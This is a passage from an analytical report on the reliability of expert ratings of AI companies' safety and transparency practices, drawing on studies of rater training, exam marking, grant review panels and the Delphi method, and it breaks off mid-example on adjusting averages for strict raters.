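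The critics mainly objected that the index rewards documentation. They called it a "pay-to-win game", in which a company can hire people to write something about every item on the list. OpenAI's GPT-4 earned half the points available for training methods and basic facts about the model, although the critics thought OpenAI had disclosed nothing significant about how it made GPT-4. By their count, releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its training data was worth only three points out of 100.

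The Stanford team replied that developers who release weights earn points on six indicators, including some on access and on keeping a record of changes. The critics found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of those six points. The reply was accurate, but those indicators hardly distinguish open models from closed ones. The overall ranking gives less support to the critics' charge of bias, because two of the three developers with open weights took the top two places in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and the third was one point behind the best closed developer.

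Teachers have a similar worry about students. Ellison's *A Systematic Review of Rubric Types* reports the criticism that rubrics encourage students to comply strategically with the listed criteria, and Jeong (2015) repeats a warning that students may think anything missing from the rubric is unimportant. AI companies can also adapt to a list of criteria, which may partly explain why Transparency Index scores rose so much in 2024, when companies first submitted their own reports.

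Whether this is a problem depends on what the index is supposed to measure. A company that publishes its energy use only to earn a point has still become more transparent, but a company can earn points for a safety policy without becoming any safer. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. SaferAI scores only the text of the frameworks, so breaking the commitment doesn't lower xAI's score.

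Stelling and colleagues accept that a company could also score well with thresholds set too high to catch dangerous abilities, or with auditors who lack expertise. They respond that companies ought to document the listed practices publicly, so a framework that scores low, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This argument defends the low scores well but gives readers little reason to trust high ones.

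### Where raters still disagree

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) tested a detailed rubric with two assessors. Each independently scored 15 security controls, such as limits on access, in each of two open-source projects for running AI models, KServe and vLLM. The rubric had four levels, 0 to 3, and listed the files that could serve as evidence for each control. The assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and differed by at most one level in 29 (96.7%).

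The published scores make it possible to calculate how often the assessors would have agreed if the same judgements had counted only as yes or no:

| How the scores count | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Four levels | 60% | 0.41 |
| Yes for level 1 or higher | 77% | 0.52 |
| Yes for level 2 or higher | 83% | 0.63 |

With only 30 scores, the difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Assessors who had to answer yes or no from the start might also have judged differently. But even with the higher cut-off, the actual assessors disagreed about one control in six, despite having the same list of files and the same copy of each project.

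Huang and colleagues found that the two assessors tended to disagree where the documentation described a control but no file showed it in operation. For example, a project may say that it scans its code for security flaws but have no automatic check that enforces this. One assessor gave KServe a 0 for such scanning and the other gave it a 2, their only disagreement of more than one level. For both projects, they also disagreed about checksums, which let users verify that nobody has altered a download.

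Scorers in the White House study had similar trouble with vague promises and uneven documentation. In both studies, scorers often had to decide how much credit to give a company's or project's own description of its practices. A publisher can settle many of these questions before scoring starts.

### Rules for evidence, silence and vague promises

Existing projects already have rules for some of these cases, but the rules differ:

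| | Transparency Index, 2023 | White House study | Security controls study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as evidence | Public information | What the company itself had published by the end of 2024 | Listed files in a fixed copy of the project |
| No evidence found | No point | No point | Level 0 |
| The criterion doesn't apply | No point for several questions on user data, unless the developer says it doesn't store or sell any | Point awarded for watermarking | Not scored |
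| Scorers disagree | They discuss it and settle on one answer | All the authors discuss it | They recheck the evidence and choose the lower score if it is still unclear |

**What counts as evidence.** Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company controls what it publishes. The rule also gives scorers less to disagree about, but it excludes most of the evidence that a company has broken its promises. The security study had an even stricter rule, and its assessors could expect to find evidence in public code for only 15 of the framework's 62 controls. Much of the evidence for the others, such as records of emergency exercises, stays inside an organisation. A rating can therefore become more reliable by leaving out things that matter. Publishers could instead allow a fixed list of outside sources, such as court records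 and testers' own reports, and give every rater the same copies.

In the White House study, a zero could mean that a company's documents fell short or that the team had found no documents. Eleven of the 16 companies got zero for protecting their model weights. Some of them may protect the weights well but keep quiet about it for security reasons, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Raters can easily be consistent if they count silence as a no, but they should also record the reason for each no. Z.ai, for example, admitted that it commissioned no outside tests. A company that said nothing on the subject would get the same score, but readers would know much less about what it did.

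SaferAI scores hedged wording such as "we may consider" lower than "we will", but raters still have to judge how much lower. On a yes/no criterion about commitments, raters should answer no whenever the company could do nothing and still keep its promise. This rule works better than a list of forbidden words, because "we will consider pausing development" sounds firm but commits the company to very little. A conditional promise such as "we will pause if the model passes this test" still counts as a yes, since outsiders could in principle catch the company breaking it.

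A company's score depends on how the publisher treats criteria that don't apply to it. Suppose four of a rating's 30 criteria concern AI-generated images, and a company whose models produce only text meets 10 of the other 26. If the publisher awards the four points anyway, the company scores 14 out of 30, or 47%. If it withholds them, the company scores 10 out of 30, or 33%. If it leaves the four criteria out, the company scores 10 out of 26, or 38%. The last option seems fairest, because the company neither gains nor loses from criteria about products it doesn't make. But raters could disagree about which criteria apply, so the publisher should decide this for every company before scoring begins.

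## Does training raters help?

In laboratory experiments, training has made ratings more accurate, particularly when raters practise on example cases and then see the correct scores. Results with experienced professionals are less encouraging. Training can teach them what a scale means, but it often leaves some of them stricter than others.

### Four kinds of training

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, sorted training programmes into four kinds. The last column gives a possible example of each for AI companies.

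| Kind of training | What raters learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rater error training | To avoid typical errors, such as halo and leniency | A warning not to let a company's reputation affect its governance grade |
| Behavioural observation training | To observe and record before they judge | Listing every outside test a company documents before choosing a score |
| Performance dimension training | What each dimension covers | An explanation of who counts as an outside tester |
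| Frame-of-reference training | What good, average and poor performance look like on each dimension | Scoring practice companies and comparing the results with reference scores |

Frame-of-reference training usually includes parts of the second and third kinds. A full version has five steps:

1. The trainer defines each dimension.
2. The trainer and the raters discuss what performance at each level looks like.
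3. Each rater scores a practice case alone.
4. The trainer reveals the reference scores, which experts have set in advance.
5. The trainer explains any gaps by pointing to the evidence.

Suppose raters practise on a fictional company, using the five-level scale for outside testing from the section on described levels. The company names two outside testers, reports that one of them had access to a version of the model without safeguards, and summarises their findings itself. The reference score is 3. A rater who gives it a 2 may have overlooked the version without safeguards, and one who gives it a 4 may have mistaken the company's summary for a tester's own report. The trainer can show each rater the sentence they missed or misread.

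A publisher would probably be wrong to save time by skipping the practice and only explaining the scale. *Rater training* separated the parts of frame-of-reference training in an experiment and found that repeated practice ratings made raters more accurate.

*Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) reports that Woehr and Huffcutt's analysis of 29 studies found moderate benefits from all four kinds of training, and that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy the most. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training works, though it improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the largest gains was in differential accuracy, the correlation between a rater's scores for several people on one dimension and the reference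 scores. A rater's overall severity doesn't affect this correlation, so the gain is better evidence that training improves rankings than that it improves letter grades.

### Why warnings about errors can backfire

Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, tested error training against accuracy training, which was similar to frame-of-reference training. She randomly assigned 108 students to four groups of 27, one of which received no training. The students then watched videos of six managers, each talking to a problem subordinate, and rated the managers on five dimensions, using seven-point scales.

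Both programmes lasted 90 minutes and used the same two practice videos. In error training, the trainer put the students' ratings on a flipchart and discussed errors such as halo and leniency. In accuracy training, the trainer explained the dimensions and their levels and told the students how close their ratings were to the reference scores. A third group received a mixture of the two, also in 90 minutes.

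| Training | Average distance from reference scores, in points | Correlation with reference scores | Excess correlation between dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Error training | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy training | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Both | 1.06 | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The last column measures halo by how much more closely the dimensions correlated in the students' ratings than in the reference scores, on a transformed scale. Error training almost eliminated halo. But the ratings of students who had only error training were not significantly closer to the reference scores than those of untrained students, although they correlated better with the reference scores. Adding error training to accuracy training lowered that correlation from 0.84 to 0.77.

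Accuracy training on its own reduced the average distance by 0.41 points, or nearly two standard deviations. This effect is much larger than the moderate average in Woehr and Huffcutt's analysis, so other programmes are unlikely to match it.

The mixed programme may have done worse because it packed twice as much information into 90 minutes. But several students told Pulakos that they had spread out their scores to avoid the errors, though they would have preferred to rate some managers more evenly.

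Experts who grade AI companies could easily do the same. Suppose a company publishes almost nothing and deserves Fs in risk assessment, governance and information sharing. An expert who has just heard a lecture on halo might raise one of them to a D so that the three grades look less alike. The grades would then show less halo but be less accurate.

Other research suggests that fewer apparent errors don't mean more accurate ratings. *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1979) found that training reduced halo, the tendency to let an overall impression influence each separate rating, without improving accuracy. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989) pooled ten studies and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between measures of rating errors and measures of accuracy. So if a company's grades differ more across domains after raters are trained, a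 publisher can't treat that as proof that the training worked.

The effect of accuracy training also depended on the wording of the scale. Training helped on only three of the five dimensions, and Pulakos thought these had the clearer descriptions. For developing a subordinate, the top level mentioned specific actions such as arranging days to discuss progress. For establishing rapport, where training made no difference, it included talking about problems in a "warm and supportive manner". Descriptions in the AI Safety Index such as "serious harms mostly controlled" are closer to the rapport example, so the Future of Life Institute would probably need to improve them before training could help much.

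### Training people who already have standards

Pulakos's students probably had few settled views about good management, whereas AI safety experts have spent years forming opinions about good safety practice. Trials with experienced professionals are therefore a better guide to how AI safety experts would respond to training.

The most impressive result comes from reviewers of research grants. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch an 11-minute training video or no video. The video explained the US National Institutes of Health's nine-point scale, on which 1 is the best score, and went through practice proposals with the correct answers. Both groups then scored four short descriptions.

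| | Video | No video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 74% | 35% |
| ICC | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ICC | 0.71 to 0.99 | 0.32 to 0.96 |

These figures don't show that the video would help people judge real proposals. The four descriptions came word for word from the scale, so the professors only had to know which number went with which description. One described a strong proposal with numerous minor weaknesses, which should get a 4. Sattler and colleagues call their results a probable "best-case scenario". The reliability estimates are also very imprecise because the professors scored only four descriptions.

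The trial still gives reason not to assume that experienced raters know their scale. Reviewers who had served on an average of 19 panels felt more familiar with it than novices did, but they were no more accurate. Sattler and colleagues think some of the confusion comes from marking students' work, where 50% is usually a fail, whereas the middle of the grant scale means "good". The AI Safety Index uses the same letters as American universities, so a professor on its panel may have a firm idea of a C that differs from the institute's description. A short video with practice cases could correct this with little effort.

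Training has done less for people who judge real work. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* compared individual feedback reports with a general report in a randomised trial of working grant reviewers. The reviewers who received individual feedback agreed no more closely on scores than the others did. The individual reports were quite simple, which may partly explain this.

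*Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998) followed 16 raters of English placement essays at the University of California, Los Angeles. Before training, the eight inexperienced raters were stricter and less consistent than the eight experienced ones. Training narrowed the gap between the groups and made most raters more consistent with themselves, but significant differences in severity remained. Research cited by Eckes found that such differences lasted for three years in other examinations.

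If AI safety experts responded to training as these essay raters did, each would apply their own standard more consistently, but some would still be harsher than others. Training would therefore help a publisher's ranking of developers more than its letter grades. Consistent differences in severity are also easier to estimate and correct than changing ones.

Training seems to have worked least well for doctors who assess trainees. Vergis and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and found that training helped in four and had no measurable effect in ten. At one academic medical centre, 31 doctors took part in a randomised trial of a workshop that combined all four kinds of training. Four weeks later, the ICC had risen from 0.40 to 0.43 among those who attended and from 0.43 to 0.53 among those who had not yet attended, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors who attended also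 became more confident in their ratings, which is worrying if their agreement did not improve.

A workshop can also change how strict raters are without making them more accurate. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes a study of 21 doctors who scored videos of medical students examining patients. Some had first attended a 90-minute workshop, where they scored and discussed four recordings. The trained doctors came no closer to an expert panel's scores than the untrained doctors did, but they were stricter.

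Training has also made ratings more reliable in some studies. A four-day course did so for doctors' ratings, and Vergis and colleagues report that the improvement lasted eight months. They consider the study of this course the only high-quality one in their review. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, the ICC rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after raters trained on a new form for assessing doctors' teaching. The form's items include whether the teacher "explicitly encouraged further learning", which is fairly easy to recognise once raters know what to look for.

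The closest parallel to grading AI companies from their documents may be a German programme in which physicians grade medical experts' written reports on people's capacity to work. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* reports only fair reliability on the main overall criterion, even though the programme's developers had tested and revised their scoring guide and trained the physicians. The developers recommend standardised training before the reviews and regular workshops afterwards, with practice reports that already have reference reviews.

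Training tends to succeed most clearly on tasks where someone could define the right answer in advance, such as matching a number to a description or recognising the level an actor was trying to portray. Doctors and essay raters have to judge quality, and they bring their own standards. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations for observing doctors' clinical skills, explains that assessors form these standards through their own training and practice. For example, an expert in interviewing patients may concentrate on the interview and neglect the rest of the consultation. Training can reduce such differences but not eliminate them.

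The length of training and the size of the studies probably matter as well. Four days of training gives doctors more time than a short workshop to practise and question their habits. Many of the medical studies were small enough to miss a real improvement, so training may have helped in some of the ten cases with no measurable effect.

### Who decides what the right grade is?

Frame-of-reference training needs reference scores, and someone must have the authority to set them. In Pulakos's experiment, the scriptwriters designed each manager's performance to show particular levels of skill. Fourteen experts studied the scripts and rating scales before scoring the videos, and they agreed very closely, with ICCs of at least 0.91. Their average scores became the reference, so "accuracy" meant agreement with experts who used the same scales as the students but had more information.

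Real AI companies aren't designed to merit a particular governance grade, such as a C+, so someone has to choose the reference grades for training. If a publisher's staff chose them, the training would teach independent experts to reproduce the publisher's opinion. The experts might agree more afterwards, but readers would learn less from there being seven of them.

A trainer can legitimately correct an expert who overlooked evidence, but has less basis for correcting one who disagrees about how much that evidence matters. Suppose that in a training exercise the reference grade for a company's risk assessment is a B, and an expert gives it a D. If the expert missed an outside tester's report, the trainer can point to the page. But the expert may have read everything and believe that a company building such a powerful model should let outsiders run all of the tests. The trainer can reply that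 the scale doesn't require this, but can't show that the expert is wrong about how much outside testing matters. If the expert raises the grade just to match the reference, the publisher loses the judgement it invited the expert to provide.

Publishers can avoid part of the problem by training experts on narrow criteria and not on overall grades. They can also use fictional companies in the training and write the companies' documents to match particular levels of a scale. Experts then can't rely on what they already think of Anthropic or Meta.

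A publisher should check its reference scores, perhaps by asking five specialists from outside the panel to score the practice documents separately. If all five give the same score, the trainer can reasonably treat a panel member's different score as a misunderstanding. If the specialists split between 2 and 3, the publisher should either clarify the scale or tell the panel that both scores are defensible. Training would then concentrate on the easier cases, since specialists will often disagree about the hard ones.

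### What could a publisher do in two hours?

Experts on an index panel are busy, and most would probably accept no more than two hours of training. The German physicians in *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training* took a three-day course and spent part of it practising on medical reports in groups of up to 12.

Two hours is not enough to cover all 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index. Pulakos wanted to teach seven dimensions in 90 minutes but had to drop two because students in a pilot couldn't absorb them all. Experts will learn faster than students, but AI companies' documents are harder to judge than a short conversation. A publisher could limit training to the three criteria it expects to cause the most confusion, such as outside testing, protection for whistleblowers and the conditions under which a company would pause development.

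The session could use three fictional dossiers of two or three pages each:

| Minutes | Activity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | The trainer explains the criteria, their levels and the rules for missing evidence | Give everyone the same definitions |
| 25–55 | Dossier 1: strong outside testing but weak protection for whistleblowers | Practise scoring each criterion on its own evidence |
| 55–85 | Dossier 2: a company that publishes very little | Practise the rules for silence and vague promises |
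| 85–115 | Dossier 3: testers who also helped the company design its own tests | Find out where the scale is still ambiguous |
| 115–120 | The trainer lists the rules that need changing | Correct the guide before real scoring begins |

For each dossier, the experts would spend about 15 minutes reading and scoring alone, then another 15 comparing their scores with the reference scores and hearing the reasons for them. The first dossier gives them a reason to score two criteria differently, so the trainer doesn't have to tell them to spread out their scores. The second dossier matters because untrained reviewers in Sattler and colleagues' trial were too generous with the weaker proposals, and several AI companies publish little that would earn a high score.

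Seven experts scoring three criteria in three dossiers would produce 63 scores, too few for a dependable reliability coefficient but enough to reveal a badly written scale. If four experts give the third dossier a 2 for outside testing and three give it a 3, the publisher should probably rewrite the scale before concluding that the experts are at fault.

A session like this would likely reduce disagreements about what the levels mean and how to treat missing evidence. It probably wouldn't make the experts equally strict or change how they weigh one practice against another.

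The publisher would also need to repeat the session for each edition. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial in which training helped journal reviewers find more errors in manuscripts, but the improvement didn't seem to last. Training can make raters stricter, as it did with the doctors in the 90-minute workshop, so the first trained panel should regrade some of the previous edition's evidence before the publisher compares the two editions.

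## Should raters calibrate by comparing and discussing their scores?

Raters should compare their scores, but only after each has scored alone. Discussion makes the members of a panel agree with each other, but in mock reviews of research grants it did not make separate panels agree. A panel's agreement after discussion is therefore weak evidence of what other experts would have decided.

People use "calibration" for three procedures. Before scoring, raters practise on shared cases. During scoring, someone monitors whether they keep to the standard. Afterwards, raters who disagree try to agree on a score.

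### Practice cases before scoring

School examinations in England use a formal version of the first procedure. *Online standardisation* describes up to three phases. Examiners first read papers alongside a provisional mark scheme, then practise marking answers whose correct marks they can look up, and finally have to qualify. Each examiner must show on a sample of real answers that they can mark to the required standard, according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), a guide from Ofqual, England's examinations regulator.

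Many boards also hold a meeting where the principal examiner explains the mark scheme and everyone discusses how it applies to particular answers. These meetings may add little for experienced examiners. Baird, Greatorex and Bell (2010) report two experiments in *What makes marking reliable?* In one, some examiners received example scripts and feedback on how they had marked them. In the other, every examiner had the mark scheme and example scripts, but only some attended the meeting. Neither the examples nor the meeting made marking more reliable. According to *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking*, it made no difference whether the examiners agreed on an interpretation or the principal examiner tried to impose one.

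Experienced examiners may already have shared a standard, so a meeting would have added little. Experts who grade AI companies have much less shared practice. The AI Safety Index is only in its fourth edition, and its grade descriptions for risk assessment changed completely between summer 2025 and summer 2026. Practice cases could therefore help these experts more than they helped the examiners.

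A qualifying test would be harder to copy, because few publishers would reject a distinguished expert for misgrading a fictional company. A publisher could instead ask any expert whose score is more than one level from the reference score to reread the rule and try another practice case.

### Monitoring during scoring

Examination boards keep checking examiners after they qualify, mostly by hiding answers with known marks among the ordinary ones. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some students' answers and agree on a "definitive" mark for each. They also set a tolerance, which is how far another examiner's mark may differ from the definitive one. In an example from Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018), the definitive mark is 6 out of 8 and the tolerance is one mark, so a 5, 6 or 7 is acceptable. A question worth one mark would probably have no tolerance.

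The boards call these hidden answers seeds. They typically make up about 5% of what an examiner marks, according to *Marking consistency metrics* by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira. If an examiner goes outside the tolerance, the system blocks them from marking that question until a team leader has reviewed their work and given feedback. After repeated failures, the board may permanently give the question to someone else. The Welsh board's *Marking quality assurance process* also requires a blocked examiner to discuss the problem with a senior colleague and mark more test items before returning.

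For long essays, boards often use whole scripts as seeds and sometimes add blind double marking, in which a second examiner marks a sample of scripts without seeing the first examiner's marks. If the two marks differ by more than the tolerance, a third examiner decides. Ofqual points out that team leaders who can see the first mark are more likely to agree with it. SaferAI's reviewers could see the scores they were checking, so their approval is weaker evidence than a blind second score.

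Even with all this monitoring, essays remain difficult to mark consistently. Rhead and colleagues analysed 16.4 million checks from the summer of 2017 and estimated the probability that a student would get the grade implied by the definitive marks. It was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification but only 0.52 for one in English language and literature. In every subject, students had a better than 95% chance of getting that grade or one next to it.

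Rhead and colleagues also found that consistency on six-mark questions stayed about the same between 2013 and 2017. These results describe examiners whom the boards were already monitoring, so they don't show how much worse the marking would be without monitoring. They also depend on which answers the boards choose as seeds. A board could make its examiners look more consistent by choosing answers that are easy to mark. Examiners may also remember a seed they have seen before.

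Seeds would work badly for the AI Safety Index. Examiners don't know whose work they are marking, but an expert reading about nine famous companies would notice a fictional tenth. An expert who covers every domain also gives only 54 grades, so a 5% seeding rate would mean fewer than three seeds. Even for examinations, Ofqual says that producing seeds may not be worthwhile when there are relatively few entries.

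They would work better for a rating with many narrow criteria. SaferAI gave 780 scores, so a 5% sample would be 39 scores. A publisher could show a scorer one passage at a time, without the company's name, and ask whether the passage makes a senior executive responsible for risk. Some scorers would recognise the wording of a well-known framework, but the publisher could avoid this by using invented passages.

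The Safety Index is better suited to blind double marking, because several experts already grade the same company in each domain. Before averaging the grades, the Future of Life Institute could look for any that are two or more letters apart. Suppose four experts give a company's governance a B, a B−, a C+ and an F. The institute could ask the fourth expert whether they had seen the company's whistleblowing policy, but it shouldn't tell them to raise the grade. An examination board can overrule an examiner because its senior examiners decide the correct mark, whereas nobody has that authority over a company's governance grade.

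### What discussion did to mock grant panels

Another option is to have the four experts discuss their grades together. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of discussion by having four panels review proposals from the same pool of 25 real cancer research applications, though not every panel received every one. The 42 panelists, 8 to 12 per panel, were scientists with experience reviewing for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

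The procedure closely followed the agency's own. Before each panel met, the three members assigned to each application wrote critiques and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel discussed only the best-scoring half of its applications. For each one, the three reviewers began by announcing and explaining their scores, and then the whole panel joined the discussion. Afterwards the three announced their final scores, and the other members scored the application privately.

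The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means no agreement beyond chance.

| Agreement | Assigned reviewers before discussion | Assigned reviewers after discussion | Whole panel after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Discussion greatly increased agreement within each panel but did not create agreement between panels. Agreement between panels appears to have fallen, partly because the initial scores cover all 25 applications and the final scores cover only those that were discussed. Leaving out the weaker applications makes the rest more alike, which lowers the coefficient. For the discussed applications alone, agreement between panels was already −0.01 before the meetings, so the coefficients are not evidence that discussion reduced it.

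There is some evidence that panels disagreed more with each other after discussion. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.71 points before discussion to 1.31 after. This increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

The gap between panels could have grown because each panel followed its most persuasive member. The average of three independent scores varies less than a single score, by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. If all three reviewers adopt one person's opinion, their average varies as much as that person's score would, so the gap should grow by a factor of about 1.7. It grew by a factor of 1.8. However, each panel discussed only applications that had started with good scores, which may have made the initial gaps unusually small.

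The recordings show that reviewers can change their scores quickly in a group. Three reviewers each announced a final score of 4 for one application. The chair remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that a 4 was "a very high score", meaning a favourable one. All three changed their scores to a less favourable 5, and the panel's average was 5.0. Another panel gave the same application a 3.0.

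Pier and colleagues counted 15 occasions when someone challenged a reviewer's score in this way. Panels with more challenges changed more scores, but four panels are too few to show that the challenges caused the changes. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) adds that other panel members anchor their scores to those the assigned reviewers announce. NIH's rules encourage this, because a member who wants to score outside the announced range has to tell the panel. Some of the agreement after discussion therefore comes from the meeting's rules.

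Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, examined 43 reviewers' initial ratings and written critiques of 25 applications and found no agreement in either. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. Two experts on an AI panel could likewise list the same faults in a safety framework, yet one could give it a C and the other an F.

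These results probably understate how well reviewers would agree on a more varied set of proposals. According to UW–Madison, where the team worked, every application in the study eventually won funding, some after revision. Reviewers would probably have found it easier to tell strong proposals from hopeless ones than to compare these. Similarly, a panel rating AI developers might agree that Anthropic is ahead of Mistral but struggle to rank OpenAI against Google DeepMind.

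Studies of real grant reviews have had mixed results. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that reviewers for a European Union programme agreed closely before their meetings, and that their independent scores were close to the scores they later agreed on, so the meetings had little disagreement to resolve. In a Finnish study that Pier and colleagues cite, 30 reviewers in two panels assessed the same 65 applications, and discussion did not improve reliability.

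Selecting reviewers carefully may not solve the problem either. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Most of the links they found between agreement and factors such as reviewers' experience and expertise were small.

Agreement after discussion is not evidence of reliability. Suppose two panels of three experts grade the same AI company, and in each panel the experts start with a B, a C and a D. Before discussion, both panels average a C. Then the expert who gave the B persuades the rest of one panel, and the expert who gave the D persuades the rest of the other. Each panel is now unanimous, but one gives the company a B and the other gives it a D. A publisher with only one panel would see three identical grades and might think the result very reliable.

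Discussion can also produce agreement that would hold in another panel. If one expert points out a tester's report that the others overlooked, experts on another panel would probably change their grades too after reading it. It therefore matters whether the experts changed their grades because of the evidence or because of each other's opinions.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method is meant to let experts learn from each other without social pressure. Experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds they see a summary of the group's answers, usually with reasons, but not who gave which answer.

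Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggest a version of this for grading companies' safety frameworks in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. Experts first grade each criterion from A to F and explain their grades. They then receive the combined grades and an anonymous summary of the reasons, discuss them in a workshop and can change their grades. The organisers can optionally repeat these steps until the experts agree. The final report describes any remaining disagreements as well as the consensus.

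The workshop weakens anonymity because experts will often reveal their grades when they defend them. Alaga and colleagues warn that participants might move towards the views of "leading" experts rather than the strongest arguments. They also expect low response rates because the process takes so much time.

Even full anonymity would not remove every kind of conformity. Pier and colleagues describe two motives for conforming that social psychologists distinguish. People may want the group's approval, or they may think the group is probably right. Anonymity mainly weakens the desire for approval. An expert who learns that the other six gave a company a C may still decide that their own F was a mistake, without learning anything new about the company.

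Raters may therefore agree more closely in a later round because they learned from each other or because they conformed. With forecasts, researchers can check the revised answers against the outcome to see whether they were more accurate. A governance grade for Meta has no such outcome, so an index needs another way to test whether revised scores are better.

A panel of seven experts could grade alone, then discuss the evidence in separate groups of three and four before revising their grades. If the discussions mostly bring out facts that any careful reader would accept, the two groups' averages should move closer together. If each group settles on its own opinion, the gap between the averages will stay the same or grow, even as agreement within each group rises. One edition of the index would give only a rough answer, but the test takes little more effort than a single discussion.

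### A sequence for an AI company panel

A publisher could keep most of the benefits of discussion by controlling when it happens and what it covers:

1. Each expert scores every criterion alone and sends the publisher the scores with brief reasons. Nobody can change these scores later.
2. The publisher picks out the largest disagreements and circulates the reasons without names or scores.
3. A chair who doesn't grade leads a discussion of what the evidence contains and what the criteria mean. Nobody announces a score or argues about how much a practice matters.
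4. The publisher adds any new facts to the evidence file and any new rules to the scoring guide.
5. Each expert revises their scores privately and records whether a fact, a rule or something else prompted each change.
6. The publisher reports both rounds and uses the first to calculate agreement.

Outside testing of Meta's model Muse Spark would be a good case for such a discussion because it could earn a 2 or a 3 on the five-level scale from the section on described levels. The publisher can ask Meta which outside organisations had access to a version without safeguards, and can write a rule about organisations that helped Meta design its tests. If the experts disagree only about how much weight outside testing deserves, the discussion should not try to resolve that disagreement.

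Writing down the answers lets other panels reach the same result. If the experts settle the question about Meta's testers only in conversation, next year's panel may settle it differently.

The panel would have to choose which grades to discuss. The mock grant panels spent about 15 minutes on each application. At that rate, the panel would need 13.5 hours to discuss all 54 domain grades, but only two hours to discuss the eight largest disagreements.

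The revised scores should normally determine the published grade, since they rest on better evidence. If most of the changes were not based on a fact or rule, the first-round average is safer. The first-round scores include misreadings that the discussion corrected, so their level of agreement may understate how reliable the final grades are. Measuring the difference would require another panel to score using the updated file and guide.

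Pier and colleagues also suggest giving every panel a few standard applications as a benchmark. Each new panel for an AI index could likewise grade the same fictional company. If last year's panel gave it a C and this year's gives it a D, readers would have some evidence that the standard had become stricter.

### Should publishers release individual grades?

The Future of Life Institute names the seven members of its panel but keeps their individual grades confidential, which makes it easier for them to be candid. AI researchers may want access to a company's models, funding for their laboratories or jobs for their students, and a public F could make these harder to get. Confidentiality also reduces pressure from colleagues. According to research that Pier and colleagues cite, people tend to conform to the majority more when they have to justify a decision to others than when they decide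 in private. An expert who expected to be the only one to fail a famous company might give it a D instead if their grade were public.

With the individual grades kept private, nobody outside the institute can check how much the panel agreed. Publishing them without names would help, but readers know who the seven experts are and might work out who gave which grades.

| What the publisher releases | What readers can learn | Risk of identifying an expert |
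|---|---|---|
| Averages only | Almost nothing about agreement | Very low |
| One agreement coefficient per domain | How closely the experts agreed overall | Very low |
| Each company's grades, sorted from best to worst | Where the experts disagreed, and by how much | Moderate if only three or four experts graded the domain |
| Each expert's full set of grades under a code letter | Who is strict, and whose grades show a personal halo | High |

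Publishing an expert's full set of grades is risky because readers who recognise one opinion can find all the others. Suppose a panel member has written that no company has a credible plan for controlling superintelligent AI, and only expert D gave all nine companies an F for existential safety. Readers could guess who expert D is and then look up that person's other 45 grades.

With a small panel, publishing the standard deviation of each company's grades is no safer than publishing the grades themselves. If three experts' grades average exactly 2.0 with a standard deviation of exactly 1.0, the grades must be a B, a C and a D.

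The case for releasing an agreement coefficient for each domain is strong, because it is informative and doesn't identify any expert. Releasing sorted grades is also reasonable for domains that at least five experts graded. Readers can calculate Krippendorff's alpha from sorted grades because it doesn't require knowing which expert gave which grade. The full sets of grades could go to an outside statistician who agrees to keep them confidential and publishes only the results. Experts on earlier panels may have graded more freely because they expected confidentiality, so a publisher should apply any new policy only to future editions and explain it before experts agree to take part.

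## Can statistics correct for strict raters, and how many raters are enough?

An outside statistician with every expert's grades could estimate how strict each expert is and adjust the averages, but only if the experts have graded some of the same companies. A larger panel also makes grades more reliable because the experts' personal differences partly cancel out. Neither method can remove the effect of an opinion that the whole panel shares.

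### When a plain average misleads

Suppose three experts each grade two of three companies.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company K | – | B (3.0) | C (2.0) | 2.5 |
| Company L | B− (2.7) | B− (2.7) | – | 2.7 |
| Company M | C (2.0) | – | D (1.0) | 1.5 |

L has a higher plain average than K. But Expert 3 graded K a full letter below Expert 2 and M a letter below Expert 1, while Experts 1 and 2 agreed about L. So Expert 3 seems one letter stricter than the others. Raising Expert 3's grades by a letter gives K a 3.0, L a 2.7 and M a 2.0, which puts K ahead.

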